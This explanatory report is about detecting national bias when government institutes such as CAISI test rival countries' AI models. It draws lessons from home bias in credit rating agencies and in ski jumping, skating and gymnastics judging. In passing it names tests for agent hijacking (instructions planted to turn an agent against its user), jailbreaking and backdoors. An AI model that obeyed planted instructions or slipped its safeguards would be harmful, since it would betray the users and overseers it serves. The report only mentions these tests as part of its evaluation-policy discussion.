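# Detecting and correcting national bias when governments evaluate rival countries' AI models

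## What home bias is and who tests whose AI models

Several governments now run or fund institutes that test AI models, and some of these institutes publish comparisons between domestic models and a rival country's. The best-known comparisons come from the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

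When an American institute ranks American models first, nobody can tell from the ranking alone whether the institute is biased or right. Chinese systems trailed the American frontier by roughly 3 to 12 months over the two years to mid-2026, according to *Red Lines*, a June 2026 study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A fair tester would therefore probably have ranked American models first too. The size of the lead a fair tester would have found is much less clear, and it matters a great deal to a company deciding whether a cheaper Chinese model is good enough.

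### Home bias and rival penalty

An evaluator shows home bias when it scores entries from its own country higher than their quality and its usual severity justify. It shows a rival penalty when it scores a rival country's entries lower than equally good entries from a third country. The definition of home bias accounts for severity because some evaluators are equally harsh with every country's entries, which doesn't favor any country.

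In this invented example, North and South are rivals, East is a third country, and each has one model. Suppose also that someone knows each model's true quality on a scale of 100, which nobody does in real life.

| | Northern model | Southern model | Eastern model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Score from the northern evaluator | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Score from the southern evaluator | 75 | 75 | 65 |

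The northern evaluator scores its own model correctly and has no home bias, but it marks the southern model ten points below an eastern model of the same quality, which is a rival penalty of ten. The southern evaluator is equally severe with both foreign models, taking five points off each. By the same standard its own model should get 65, but it gets 75, which is a home bias of ten. The northern evaluator is right to rank the northern model first, but it is still biased because it reports a lead of 20 points over the southern model when the true lead is 10.

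Without the row of true qualities, we can still see that the northern evaluator is five points more generous than the southern one on the northern and eastern models, and 15 points less generous on the southern model. After allowing for severity, the two evaluators disagree only about the southern model, by 20 points. The scores do not show which evaluator is responsible. If the southern model's true quality were 80, the whole 20 points would be northern penalty; if it were 60, they would all be southern home bias. Without the eastern model, the cause would be even harder to identify, because the northern evaluator's 20-point gap could then come from raising its own model's score or lowering the other's. This is why third-country models are useful, and why a neutral evaluator (one from a country with no entry) is more useful still. With enough evaluators and models, statisticians can estimate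 such effects by regression, but only if the data contain this kind of overlap.

### How a test runs and where favoritism can enter

To test a model, an institute first picks a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It then chooses the test set-up: the prompt, the tools the model may use, the token budget (how much text the model may produce while working), the machines it runs on, and whether safeguards are in place (training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests). A person, a program or another AI model, called a model grader, grades the answers. The institute then adds up the scores and publishes a report. Favoritism can enter at five points: the choice of models, the choice of benchmarks, the set-up, the grading and the announcement.

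A tester can widen a gap by comparing a rival's older or smaller model with the newest domestic one. CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, so the result depends partly on whether those were the right models to compare. Leaving a country out altogether is also a choice, and it does not automatically help the side the tester favors. The think tank CNAS complained in June 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. CNAS argued that such omissions hurt American companies because all the published dangers are then dangers of American models.

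Models have different strengths, so the choice of benchmarks can determine how they rank. CAISI used 19, some public and some private ones that it built with universities and other federal agencies. Developers are unlikely to have trained on a held-out benchmark, whose tasks are not public, but outsiders cannot check whether those tasks happen to suit one side. Benchmarks about values raise a different problem. In one test, CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and counted Chinese Communist Party talking points in the answers. According to CNAS, models from OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the baseline for an "uncensored" system. A test that uses American models as its baseline can detect a Chinese slant but not an American one.

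Outsiders probably find bias hardest to spot in how a test is set up. A tester can change a model's score in an afternoon by fixing the prompt format or raising the token budget, and testers who work with their own country's models every day tend to know which fixes those models need. Where a model is hosted can also affect the result. CAISI ran the Chinese models locally for its talking-points test so that the scores reflected the models' weights and not the filters in a Chinese app. That was sensible for that test, but the same choice could tilt a comparison on harmful requests. A closed American model normally reaches the tester with its developer's filters in place, while an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, comes without them.

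The more judgment grading requires, the more room it leaves for favoritism. A program that checks whether code runs gives the same result wherever the code came from, but a person deciding whether an answer repeats an "inaccurate and misleading" narrative may well be influenced by the answer's origin. Using a model as the grader does not rule out favoritism, because that model also comes from a developer in some country.

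Finally, an announcement can be slanted even when the scores are sound. NIST soberly reported its main performance finding, that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. In the same release, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The benchmarks have some bearing on the first remark but cannot support the second, because all the foreign models in the comparison came from one Chinese company. An institute can also slant its results by withholding detail. CNAS describes the evaluations published by one Chinese state institute as "cursory, anonymized results", and a reader cannot check a score for favoritism without knowing whose model received it.

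### Deliberate slant, unconscious slant and slanted mandates

A tester may slant a comparison on purpose, for example by rerunning a domestic model until it does well and reporting only the last run. Unconscious slant is more common. When a familiar domestic model fails an easy task, the engineer suspects a bug and investigates, but records the same failure by a rival's model as a finding. A mandate can also be slanted if it directs the questions at one country, even when honest testers carry it out fairly.

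Unconscious slant, deliberate slant and a one-sided mandate call for different remedies. A blind protocol, in which testers or graders don't know whose model they are scoring, should work well against unconscious slant and makes deliberate slant harder. It doesn't correct a one-sided mandate, because that bias is in the questions themselves, which are chosen before anyone grades an answer.

CAISI has a public mandate of this kind. The *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", to publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". It also directs CAISI to work with national security agencies to assess the security vulnerabilities, including backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave), and "malign foreign influence" that might come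 with adversaries' AI systems in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Those assessments should also cover the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international AI competition.

Of these items, only the one on capabilities names both sides. The plan also provides for some checks on American models. CAISI must work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The administration also wants federal agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". This ideological check works through procurement guidelines and, unlike the check on Chinese models, doesn't produce published test scores that the press can quote.

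None of this proves that the scores are wrong. A government has ordinary security reasons to check a rival's software for backdoors before checking its own suppliers'. But readers learn how often Chinese models repeat their government's line and get no comparable figure for models from other countries.

### Who the evaluators are

CAISI is part of NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce, so it ultimately answers to a member of the president's cabinet. Under the Biden administration it was called the AI Safety Institute. The center is small, and Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. The bill's sponsor called that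 sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but later withdrew it.

The Commerce Department also has a stake in the outcome, because it promotes the same products it grades. Under the Action Plan, it is supposed to assemble export packages of American AI, from chips to models, for allied countries, and NIST describes CAISI as a key element in its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". By August 2026, CAISI had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026).

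UK AISI dates from late 2023, like its American counterpart, and is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which funds it. It is close to neutral when comparing American and Chinese models, though Britain is an American ally and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of open sources up to October 2024, found no single Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute, but several state-linked institutions did similar work. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that has evaluated AI products since 2018. Its test platform, Fangsheng, covers gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", a category that Chinese state bodies may well define differently from Western institutes. CAICT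 also manages an industry alliance of companies and research institutions. Developers probably submit to its tests largely because a good score helps them sell their products.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution. According to the same survey, its main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and contribute technical breakthroughs. Safety is not its stated focus, but it maintains OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and built SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that covers toxic content, manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has about as clear a stake in how Chinese models perform as the Commerce Department has in how American models perform.

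### What hangs on the results

On November 20, 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on American companies that build Chinese open-weight models into their products. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) explains that the investigation also covered where the models come from, how developers trained them, and whether American firms have a cheap domestic alternative. The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, counts 12 recommendations. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, start an American open-weight initiative, and have Chinese models evaluated systematically. If Congress and the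 administration follow that advice, government test scores will affect who may sell to whom.

In the foreword to the report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee cite as a reason for alarm NIST's finding that a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu was the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. A high score on a test of dangerous capability can therefore hurt a rival as much as a low score on a test of usefulness. Anyone looking for a rival penalty has to decide in advance, for each benchmark, whether a high or a low score counts as unfavorable.

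Governments sometimes restrict rival countries' models without waiting for test results, or at least without citing them. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the chairman's statement relies on the committee's own investigation and does not mention CAISI. The administration was also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. A large market is at stake, since in October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

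The think tank CNAS wants the government to do much more testing. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. CNAS proposes that the department publish a national security risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release and have any classified parts ready for government use within 96 hours. This would cover new model families and significant upgrades from at least seven named developers. Each assessment would compare the model with American and Chinese peers and include at least the tests from CAISI's 2025 reports for agent hijacking (planting instructions that turn an AI agent against its user), jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards) and censorship. CNAS asks Congress for at least $10–20 million a year for this work alone, which is one to two times CAISI's entire 2026 appropriation.

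Parts of this plan would reduce favoritism. The department would have to announce beforehand which developers and systems it will test, and it would use a standard set of benchmarks, so officials could no longer pick models and tests after seeing the results. Other parts would make favoritism worse. The minimum set consists of tests on which Chinese models had already done badly, the department would have no matching duty to assess American releases, and three days is not long to find out whether a poor score comes from the model or from a faulty set-up. CNAS argues that even a preliminary evaluation is better than none, since American companies are adopting these models anyway. That is a fair point about security flaws, where a quick warning is useful even if the exact number is off, but it is weaker for comparisons of quality, which are only useful if the numbers are accurate.

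Speed would not help with Chinese readers. In September 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu published a translation of the CNAS study under the title *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which calls the study the work of American hawks. Huxiu's editors do not dispute any of the test scores in their introduction, but they warn that the text does not represent objective fact and ask readers to read it critically, as a guide to how Americans think about Chinese AI.

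## Credit rating agencies and their home countries

A sovereign credit rating is a letter grade for a government's ability and willingness to repay its debts. The best grade is AAA, the worst is usually D (for default), and analysts call each step on the scale a notch. The grades affect what a government pays to borrow, partly because some pension funds and money market funds are only allowed to buy bonds above a certain grade. Three American agencies, Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominate the business.

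Credit rating agencies work much like the institutes that test AI models. Each organization publishes a single grade that mixes data with judgment. Analysts propose a rating from economic and political indicators, and a committee can depart from it at its discretion. The agencies also don't score a country at the same moment, as figure skating judges do with a routine. But agencies from different countries do rate the same governments, and economists have decades of those ratings to compare.

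### Nine agencies and their own governments

Fuchs and Gehring (2017), in *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, ran the first systematic test of whether agencies favor their home countries. They collected the ratings that nine agencies gave to 143 governments and territories between January 1990 and June 2013. The nine were the three American agencies, Dagong in China, DBRS in Canada, Feri in Germany, JCR and R&I in Japan, and Capital Intelligence in Cyprus. Fuchs and Gehring converted the letter ratings to numbers, from 1 for the bottom grades to 21 for AAA, and took monthly averages.

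In June 2013, credit rating agencies in China, Japan and the United States rated their own countries higher than other agencies did. Dagong gave China 21 points, while the other agencies averaged 18. Japan averaged 20.5 from its own two agencies and 17.4 from the rest, and the United States averaged 20.7 from American agencies and 19.8 from the others. The gap was tiny for Germany and Canada, since nearly every agency rated them AAA. These raw gaps look suspicious, but they don't establish home bias, because an agency might rate every country generously.

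To deal with this, Fuchs and Gehring estimated a regression, which in simplified form is:

rating = β × home + economic factors + political factors + agency effect + month effect + error

"Home" is 1 when an agency rates the country where it has its headquarters, and 0 otherwise. The agency effect accounts for how generous each agency is on average, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect all ratings at once. The economic factors include income per head, growth, inflation, public and external debt, the trade balance and past defaults. The political factors include democracy, recent elections, the rule of law and conflict. These controls alone explain 86% of the variation in ratings. The coefficient β measures how many notches higher an agency rates its own government than a foreign government with the same measured characteristics.

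The answer was 0.95, or almost one notch. In the period from September 2008, when the financial crisis broke out, it was 1.7.

The United States may have advantages that the controls miss, such as the dollar's status as the world's reserve currency, which makes an American default less likely. Because three of the nine agencies are American, these advantages could be mistaken for home bias. Fuchs and Gehring therefore ran a stricter version with a separate effect for every rated country in every year. This removes anything about the United States in 2010, for example, that all the agencies could see, including the dollar's status. It leaves only the disagreement between agencies about the same country in the same year, after allowing for each agency's average generosity. The home effect shrank to 0.7 notches but stayed statistically significant. This figure is more convincing because a real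 quality gap between countries can't produce it unless the home agency knows something that the others don't.

### Language, banks and alliances

Fuchs and Gehring's definition of home bias also covers favoritism toward countries with close ties to the agency's home country. Their results differ a lot across the kinds of ties they tested.

Language had the most consistent effect. The linguistic distance between two countries is scored from 0 to 100, based on how distantly related their inhabitants' languages are. The United States is 79 points from the Netherlands and 99 from China. In the crisis period, a 20-point greater distance was associated with a rating about half a notch lower. This effect is smaller in the stricter regressions but remains. Sharing an official language was associated with a rating about 0.7 notches higher in the basic regression, but with almost no difference in the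 stricter ones.

Agencies also gave higher ratings to countries where their home country's banks had a lot of money at risk. Banks and other financial firms own large stakes in several agencies, and they lose money when a country they have lent to is downgraded. The effect is small. In the crisis period, a country's share of the home banks' total foreign exposure had to be 22 percentage points higher to raise its rating by one notch. Ireland made up 5.5% of German banks' foreign exposure in January 2009, which would raise its rating by about a quarter of a notch. The effect is only borderline significant under the strictest controls, and the data exclude Chinese and Cypriot banks.

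Fuchs and Gehring found only weak evidence that political alliances affect ratings. Countries that vote with an agency's home country at the United Nations got better ratings only in the crisis period, and this effect did not hold under stricter controls. The result for American military aid was similarly shaky, and export ties and ethnic distance had no detectable effect. Governments do have ways to pressure agencies, however, because banks can only use ratings from officially recognized agencies when they calculate how much capital they must hold. The United States denied Dagong this recognition in 2010. In 2012 the American securities regulator took action against Egan-Jones, a small American agency, two weeks after it had downgraded the United States. The regulator alleged misstatements in an old application, and the agency's owner said the firm would not be intimidated.

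Fuchs and Gehring conclude that culture explains most of the home bias. When they added the two language measures to the basic regression, the home effect dropped from 0.95 to about zero. An American agency seems to treat other English-speaking countries about as favorably as the United States. This result calls for some caution, because every home country shares a language with its own agency, which makes the effects of home and language hard to separate.

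Culture could matter because analysts know more about familiar countries or because they feel more optimistic about them. The evidence is against the first explanation. Home agencies were no quicker than foreign ones to change their ratings of the home country, and if anything they were slower. Neither having an office in a country nor controlling for how much economic information the country publishes reduced the language effect.

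The evidence for optimism is thinner, coming from one agency, Feri, and one survey that asked Germans how much they trusted people from other European countries. Feri gave higher ratings to the countries that Germans trusted more. When Fuchs and Gehring controlled for trust, the language effect fell by only a quarter, from 0.020 to 0.015 notches per point of distance, but was no longer significant. The loss of significance may be mostly due to the sample shrinking from 8,730 ratings to 2,334, because the survey covered so few countries.

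### How solid the home effect is

The main regressions use more than 75,000 monthly ratings, but they include only nine pairs of an agency and its home country, three of which involve the United States. Ratings also hardly change from month to month. Fuchs and Gehring allow for this repetition when they calculate the uncertainty, but with so few home countries, one or two unusual agencies could still have a large influence on the average.

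Separate regressions for each agency help somewhat here, and they also allow for agencies weighing debt, growth or democracy differently. With the ordinary method, four agencies (Capital Intelligence, Dagong, Fitch and R&I) rated their home country significantly higher than their treatment of other countries would predict. That method understates the bias when the home country is already at the top of the scale, since Feri, for example, cannot rate Germany above AAA. With a method designed for ranked categories, the home effect was significant for Feri, Fitch, JCR, Moody's and S&P. Only DBRS is missing from both lists, so the pattern looks fairly general.

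Fuchs and Gehring also note that rating agencies put less weight on government debt and trade deficits when rating their home country than when rating others. This would be hard to excuse as a difference in philosophy, since an agency that thinks debt is harmless should think so everywhere. Bias is harder to detect when an agency applies the same criteria to every country but has picked criteria that suit its own, because the regressions for single agencies would show no bias. The choice of benchmarks creates the same problem in AI testing.

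Comparing the ratings with later defaults would help show which were more accurate, but governments with their own rating agency rarely default. Cyprus did in 2013, according to S&P, though Fitch disagreed. In June of that year, the local agency, Capital Intelligence, rated Cyprus B, while foreign agencies averaged CCC, about two and a half notches lower. The foreign agencies were more accurate in this one case.

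### A lenient scale is not the same as home bias

Domestic and foreign raters differ most on Chinese companies, where a lenient scale can easily be mistaken for favoritism. Jiang and Packer (2017), in *Credit ratings of domestic and global agencies*, compared Chinese agencies with Moody's and S&P. For 58 non-financial companies rated by both, the Chinese ratings averaged close to AAA, and the global ratings were nearly seven notches lower. That gap is around seven to ten times the home effect that Fuchs and Gehring found for governments.

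Regulation is a likelier explanation for this than patriotism. Chinese regulators required a rating of AAA before a company could offer certain bonds to the public, and AA before investors could use bonds as collateral in some markets. A rating below those levels was close to useless, so the agencies gave almost every company one of the top few grades. The regulators evidently knew that the domestic and international scales differed, because they let insurers buy overseas bonds rated BBB− by an international agency but required a rating above A for domestic corporate bonds. Jiang and Packer report similar but smaller gaps in Japan in the 1990s, where local agencies rated companies two to four notches higher than American agencies did.

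S&P rated some Chinese companies on both its global scale and a scale for Greater China. The regional ratings were about 2.7 notches higher, but the two scales ranked the companies in almost the same order. Because the same agency was judging the same companies, the difference is not evidence of whom S&P favors.

To compare the Chinese and global ratings fairly, Jiang and Packer converted the global ratings to the Chinese scale while keeping the companies in the same order. They gave AAA to the companies with the best global ratings, AA+ to the next group and AA to the rest, in roughly the same proportions as the Chinese agencies had used. After this adjustment, 76% of the companies had the same rating from both sides. The other 24% reflect real disagreement about which companies are safer. Chinese agencies gave more credit for size, while global agencies gave more credit for profits and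 marked companies down more for debt. The global agencies also gave more credit for state ownership, the opposite of what one would expect if the Chinese agencies were trying to flatter their government.

The Chinese agencies may still favor domestic companies. The study can't rule this out because it covers only Chinese companies, and measuring favoritism requires comparing how the same agency rates domestic and foreign ones. It does show that a seven-notch gap isn't evidence of favoritism on its own. Similarly, if a Chinese institute scores Chinese models higher than CAISI does, the difference alone isn't evidence of favoritism, at least until both have scored some third-country models.

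A lenient rating scale still does damage, because investors can't tell which issuers are risky when nearly all of them are rated highly. More than 90% of local bond issuers had a rating of AA or higher from domestic agencies, according to Caixin Global's *Controversy Swirls as Global Rating Firms Customized for China* (2018). One of them, a state-owned company in Xinjiang, defaulted on a 500 million yuan bond in August 2018 while still rated AA, and its rating agency cut it to C afterwards.

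### Later studies and the agencies' defense

Yalta and Yalta (2018), in *Are the Credit Rating Agencies Biased Against MENA Countries?*, also found a strong bias toward the United States, using the three American agencies' ratings of 99 countries. They found no bias against the Middle East or any other region, and showed that leaving out relevant variables can easily make a regional bias appear where none exists. Omitted variables could also affect their American result. Because the data include only American agencies, the "home bias" is whatever the model fails to explain about one country, the United States, including the effect of the dollar.

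Kapstein, Rexer and colleagues (2024), in *Penalties and Premiums in Sovereign Credit Ratings*, dealt with missing variables more carefully by letting a machine learning method choose the controls. They looked at 24 country characteristics, such as region, colonial history and membership in international clubs. Before any controls, 17 of these were associated with significantly higher or lower ratings from the American agencies, but only 10 were once the controls were added. Members of the G7, the EU and the OECD still got better ratings than their fundamentals justified, and Asian and Latin American countries got worse ones. As a check, they built a bond portfolio from the ratings their model predicted, and it earned 0.14 percentage points a year more than a portfolio based on the actual ratings, with slightly less risk. This is decent evidence that the actual ratings contain errors, but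 it doesn't show whether national loyalty caused them.

African governments have complained the loudest about unfair treatment by the agencies, and the evidence on whether they are right conflicts. Kapstein and colleagues found that the agencies rate African countries too high. A review by Loussouarn and Vasse (2025), in *Sovereign Credit Ratings in Developing Countries*, compared default rates instead. Countries in Sub-Saharan Africa often defaulted less than other countries with the same rating, which would suggest that the agencies rate them too low. But there were only 51 defaults by rated governments between 1990 and 2023, and many African defaults happened before the countries had ratings. Loussouarn and Vasse warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

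Fuchs and Gehring's weakest result, their failure to find an effect of alliances, has also been questioned. *Bias or ignorance?* (Dähler, 2020) argues that political favoritism would show up after controlling for unreported debts to China and emergency credit lines between central banks. The draft appeared before the analysis was finished, so this is still a hypothesis, but Dähler's examples, from ratings issued between 2013 and 2020, are striking. The table below converts them to the 21-point scale.

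| Rated country | Dagong | American agencies, average | American average minus Dagong |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 20.7 | +6.7 |
| China | 21 | 17 | −4 |
| Israel | 15 | 17.3 | +2.3 |
| Japan (S&P and Fitch only) | 16 | 16.5 | +0.5 |

The two sides nearly agree on Japan, so Dagong doesn't seem to be much harsher in general. They differ by a combined 10.7 notches on each other's countries. The home bias that Fuchs and Gehring measured would explain about a third of that gap, even at its crisis level of 1.7 notches on each side. The rest could be a rival penalty, an unusually large home bias at Dagong, or sincere disagreement about what makes a government creditworthy. Kapstein and colleagues mention research that found that Dagong systematically underrates democracies and overrates authoritarian governments, which would fit any of the three explanations.

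Dagong, the one agency based in a rival of the United States, only began rating governments in 2010, so Fuchs and Gehring had about three years of its data. Their finding that alliances don't matter much therefore rests mostly on agencies from the United States and friendly countries, and it gives little reason to expect American and Chinese evaluators to treat each other fairly.

The agencies do not appear to have answered Fuchs and Gehring directly, but they offer a general defense in their published methods. They describe ratings as opinions about relative risk, and Fitch argues that no quantitative model can capture everything relevant. On this view, a gap between a rating and a regression's prediction is just expert judgment. Loussouarn and Vasse accept part of this defense, calling a deviation biased only if it is subjective, systematic and wrong.

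The main dispute is over the agencies' own forecasts, which the regressions leave out. An agency would call a forecast legitimate information. Fuchs and Gehring had no way to control for the forecasts, but they argue that doing so would have been a mistake anyway, because a forecast leaves plenty of room for optimism about one's own country and controlling for it could hide the bias they were looking for. They seem right, given that home agencies showed no sign of knowing more. Fitch has made the question easier to settle by publishing the rating its statistical model produces, the number of notches its committee added or subtracted, and the reasons. Anyone can check whether the committee favors the United States over other countries. Moody's and S&P blend data and judgment, so outsiders have to guess how much of a rating came from judgment.

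### Founding rival agencies

Governments that distrust the American agencies have mostly tried to set up their own. The European Parliament discussed a European rating foundation in 2011, and the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) announced plans for an agency in 2016. According to Loussouarn and Vasse, neither plan succeeded, and money was a major obstacle in Europe. The African Union has gone further and published a draft structure for an African agency in February 2025. African governments would own and fund the agency that rates them. Loussouarn and Vasse warn that political conflicts of interest could replace commercial ones.

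In July 2017, China's central bank also allowed foreign agencies to rate bonds in the country's main domestic market, according to Caixin Global's *China Opens Interbank Bond Market to Foreign Credit Ratings Firms* (2017). A foreign agency has no home country to favor there, but it must register locally and accept the central bank's oversight, including on-site checks. Because it depends on the host government's permission, it may not stay entirely neutral.

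Fuchs and Gehring recommend that regulations relying on ratings require several, ideally from agencies in different countries and cultures. If an agency gives its own government 0.95 extra notches, averaging its rating with those of two unbiased foreign agencies cuts the excess to about 0.3 notches, but averaging the ratings of three agencies from the same country doesn't reduce the bias.

However, each new agency brings its own home bias, as Dagong did with its AAA for China. Averaging also does nothing for most countries, which have no agency of their own, and it includes any penalties that agencies apply to their home countries' rivals. Adding Dagong to the three American agencies in the table would have lowered the average rating of the United States by 1.7 notches. Whether that would have corrected a bias or added one depends on which agencies were right about the United States, and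 we can't determine that from the ratings.

The effect of extra ratings also depends on how they are used. Some Chinese rules use the lowest rating when several are available, which stops a generous home agency from inflating the result but lets the harshest agency determine it. Letting the borrower choose is probably worse. Jiang and Packer cite research on American agencies in the 1990s, which found that after a new competitor began rating complex securities, ratings rose at all the agencies and became a poorer guide to bond prices.

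## National favoritism among ski jumping, skating and gymnastics judges

In ski jumping, figure skating and gymnastics, several judges from different countries score the same performance, so researchers can compare the score from a judge of the athlete's own country with those from the rest of the panel. Because all the judges saw the same performance, researchers mostly don't need to estimate how good it really was, whereas anyone who wants to call a credit rating too generous first has to estimate how creditworthy the country really is.

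### Five judges and one jump

Instruments measure the length of a ski jump, and five judges mark its style out of 20, in half-point steps. The organizers drop the highest and lowest marks and add up the other three. Suppose a panel with one Polish judge and no Slovenian judge scores a Polish jumper and then a Slovenian one. The marks in this example are invented.

| | Polish judge | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Average of judges 2–5 | Gap |
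|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish jumper | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18 | 18 | 17.5 | 18 | +0.5 |
| Slovenian jumper | 18 | 18 | 18 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.75 | +0.25 |

The Polish judge scored the Polish jumper half a point above the average of the other four judges. The same judge also scored the Slovenian a quarter of a point above their average, which looks like ordinary leniency. The remaining quarter of a point is the estimate of home bias. The other judges also scored the Polish jump higher than the Slovenian one, so the Polish judge probably picked the right winner but exaggerated the difference.

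Two jumps prove very little, since judges disagree all the time for innocent reasons. With thousands of marks, researchers can estimate a regression much like the one Fuchs and Gehring used for credit ratings:

mark = β × compatriot + performance effect + judge effect + error

The performance effect replaces the economic and political factors and controls for everything the judges had in common, such as the quality of the jump, the wind and the crowd. As before, the judge effect controls for each judge's leniency, and β is the home bias, here measured in points.

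The result doesn't show which judges are biased, since an honest Polish judge will look biased if the others are all unfair to Poland. If the other judges raise their marks to please the Polish judge, the gap between their marks and the Polish judge's shrinks, and the regression understates how much the Polish jumper gained. To detect this, researchers have to compare an athlete's marks with and without a compatriot on the panel. That comparison no longer cancels out the quality of the performance, because the athlete performed on different days.

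### How much judges favor their compatriots

Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found home bias in both ski jumping and figure skating. The skating data covered 16 events in the 2000–01 and 2001–02 seasons, with about 25,000 marks for 2,976 performances. A follow-up paper, *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012), restates the main result that skating judges placed their compatriots 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges did. The standard deviation is the usual spread of judges' marks for a single performance, so the bias was almost half as large as ordinary disagreement. A bias of that size can't be identified from one mark, but 20 to 25 performances are enough to detect it statistically.

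The bias in ski jumping was still there a decade later. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022), in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, studied every World Cup, World Championship and Olympic competition from the 2010/11 season to 2016/17. The data included 76,775 marks from 203 competitions, according to Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations*. Russian judges gave their compatriots 0.22 points more than the other judges did, while the usual spread for a jump was 0.3 points. Among the twelve countries with the most data, only the Norwegian and Finnish judges showed no favoritism.

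Judges from countries with more perceived corruption, as measured by Transparency International's index, were more biased. Science Norway notes that this doesn't mean anyone paid the judges, and suggests that countries differ in how far they tolerate bending the rules. The link may not hold in every sport. According to *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025), a review of 68 publications, Zitzewitz also found it in skating, but a later study of gymnastics did not.

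Of those publications, 34 tested actual marks for favoritism toward compatriots, and 28 found it or saw signs of it. Eight found none, or none in some disciplines. Most of the null results are weak, and so are some of the positive ones, because half of the 34 studies didn't account for some judges being more lenient than others. Braeunig puts more trust in twelve studies that used regressions to account for this. They consistently found favoritism, and the comparable estimates of its size range from 13% to 50% of the usual spread of marks for one performance.

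National favoritism is common among judges but not inevitable. The best null results come from *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018), which allowed for leniency and found essentially no national bias in acrobatic gymnastics (257 marks for compatriots) or trampoline (343 marks). The same method showed a clear bias in men's artistic gymnastics.

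National favoritism also seems to be larger where the rules leave more to opinion. In ice dance, which has fewer jumps, it is about twice as large as in singles skating. Zitzewitz's follow-up found that having a compatriot judge had no effect on the points for a program's difficulty, which come from a formula. Braeunig warns that most studies compare the sizes of the estimates without testing the difference, and that two studies found no significant gap between subjective and objective marks.

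### Loyalty or shared taste

Judges could favor compatriots without meaning to. A judge and a skater from the same country often learned the same style from the same coaches, and the judge has seen the skater many times at domestic competitions. Comparing judges on one panel can't rule out unintentional bias, since a French judge who sincerely likes French skating will also give French skaters higher marks than the other judges do.

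Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, found a way to separate judges' loyalty to compatriots from their taste. They collected nearly 207,000 judges' scores from the ten seasons since 2016, when the International Skating Union (ISU) stopped hiding which judge gave which mark. On average, judges scored compatriots higher by about 1.73% of the season's best score in that event. If the best score is 200 points, the difference is about 3.5 points in that judge's own score.

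In some competitions, skaters draw lots for the starting order. The bonus judges gave a compatriot was 1.99% of the scale when the compatriot drew the first slot and 1.29% when the compatriot drew the last. The draw shouldn't affect a judge's taste, but it might affect strategy. A judge marking an early skater doesn't yet know what score it will take to beat the others, while a judge marking the last skater can see whether a bonus would make any difference.

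If taste and familiarity affect scores equally at every starting position, they can explain at most 1.29 of the average bonus of 1.64 in these competitions. At least a fifth of the bonus must then have another cause, though the rest could be innocent. The assumption may not hold, however, because a judge has few performances to compare early in a competition and may rely more on her existing opinion of a skater she knows. That would make the innocent part of the bonus larger for early starters.

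Oversight seems to reduce national bias. The average bonus was 2.43% of the scale in the two seasons before the summer of 2018, 1.92% in the next period and 1.44% from 2021/22 on. In 2018 the ISU suspended two Chinese judges for national bias at the Winter Olympics and began requiring a report on suspected bias after every competition. It tightened these reviews around the time of the second drop. The marking scale also changed in 2018, so the suspensions may not explain all of the first drop.

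### Compensation and vote trading

A judge's national bias does less harm if the other judges offset it. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) reports that when a ski jumper had a compatriot on the panel, the other four judges lowered their marks very slightly, which cancelled the compatriot's bonus.

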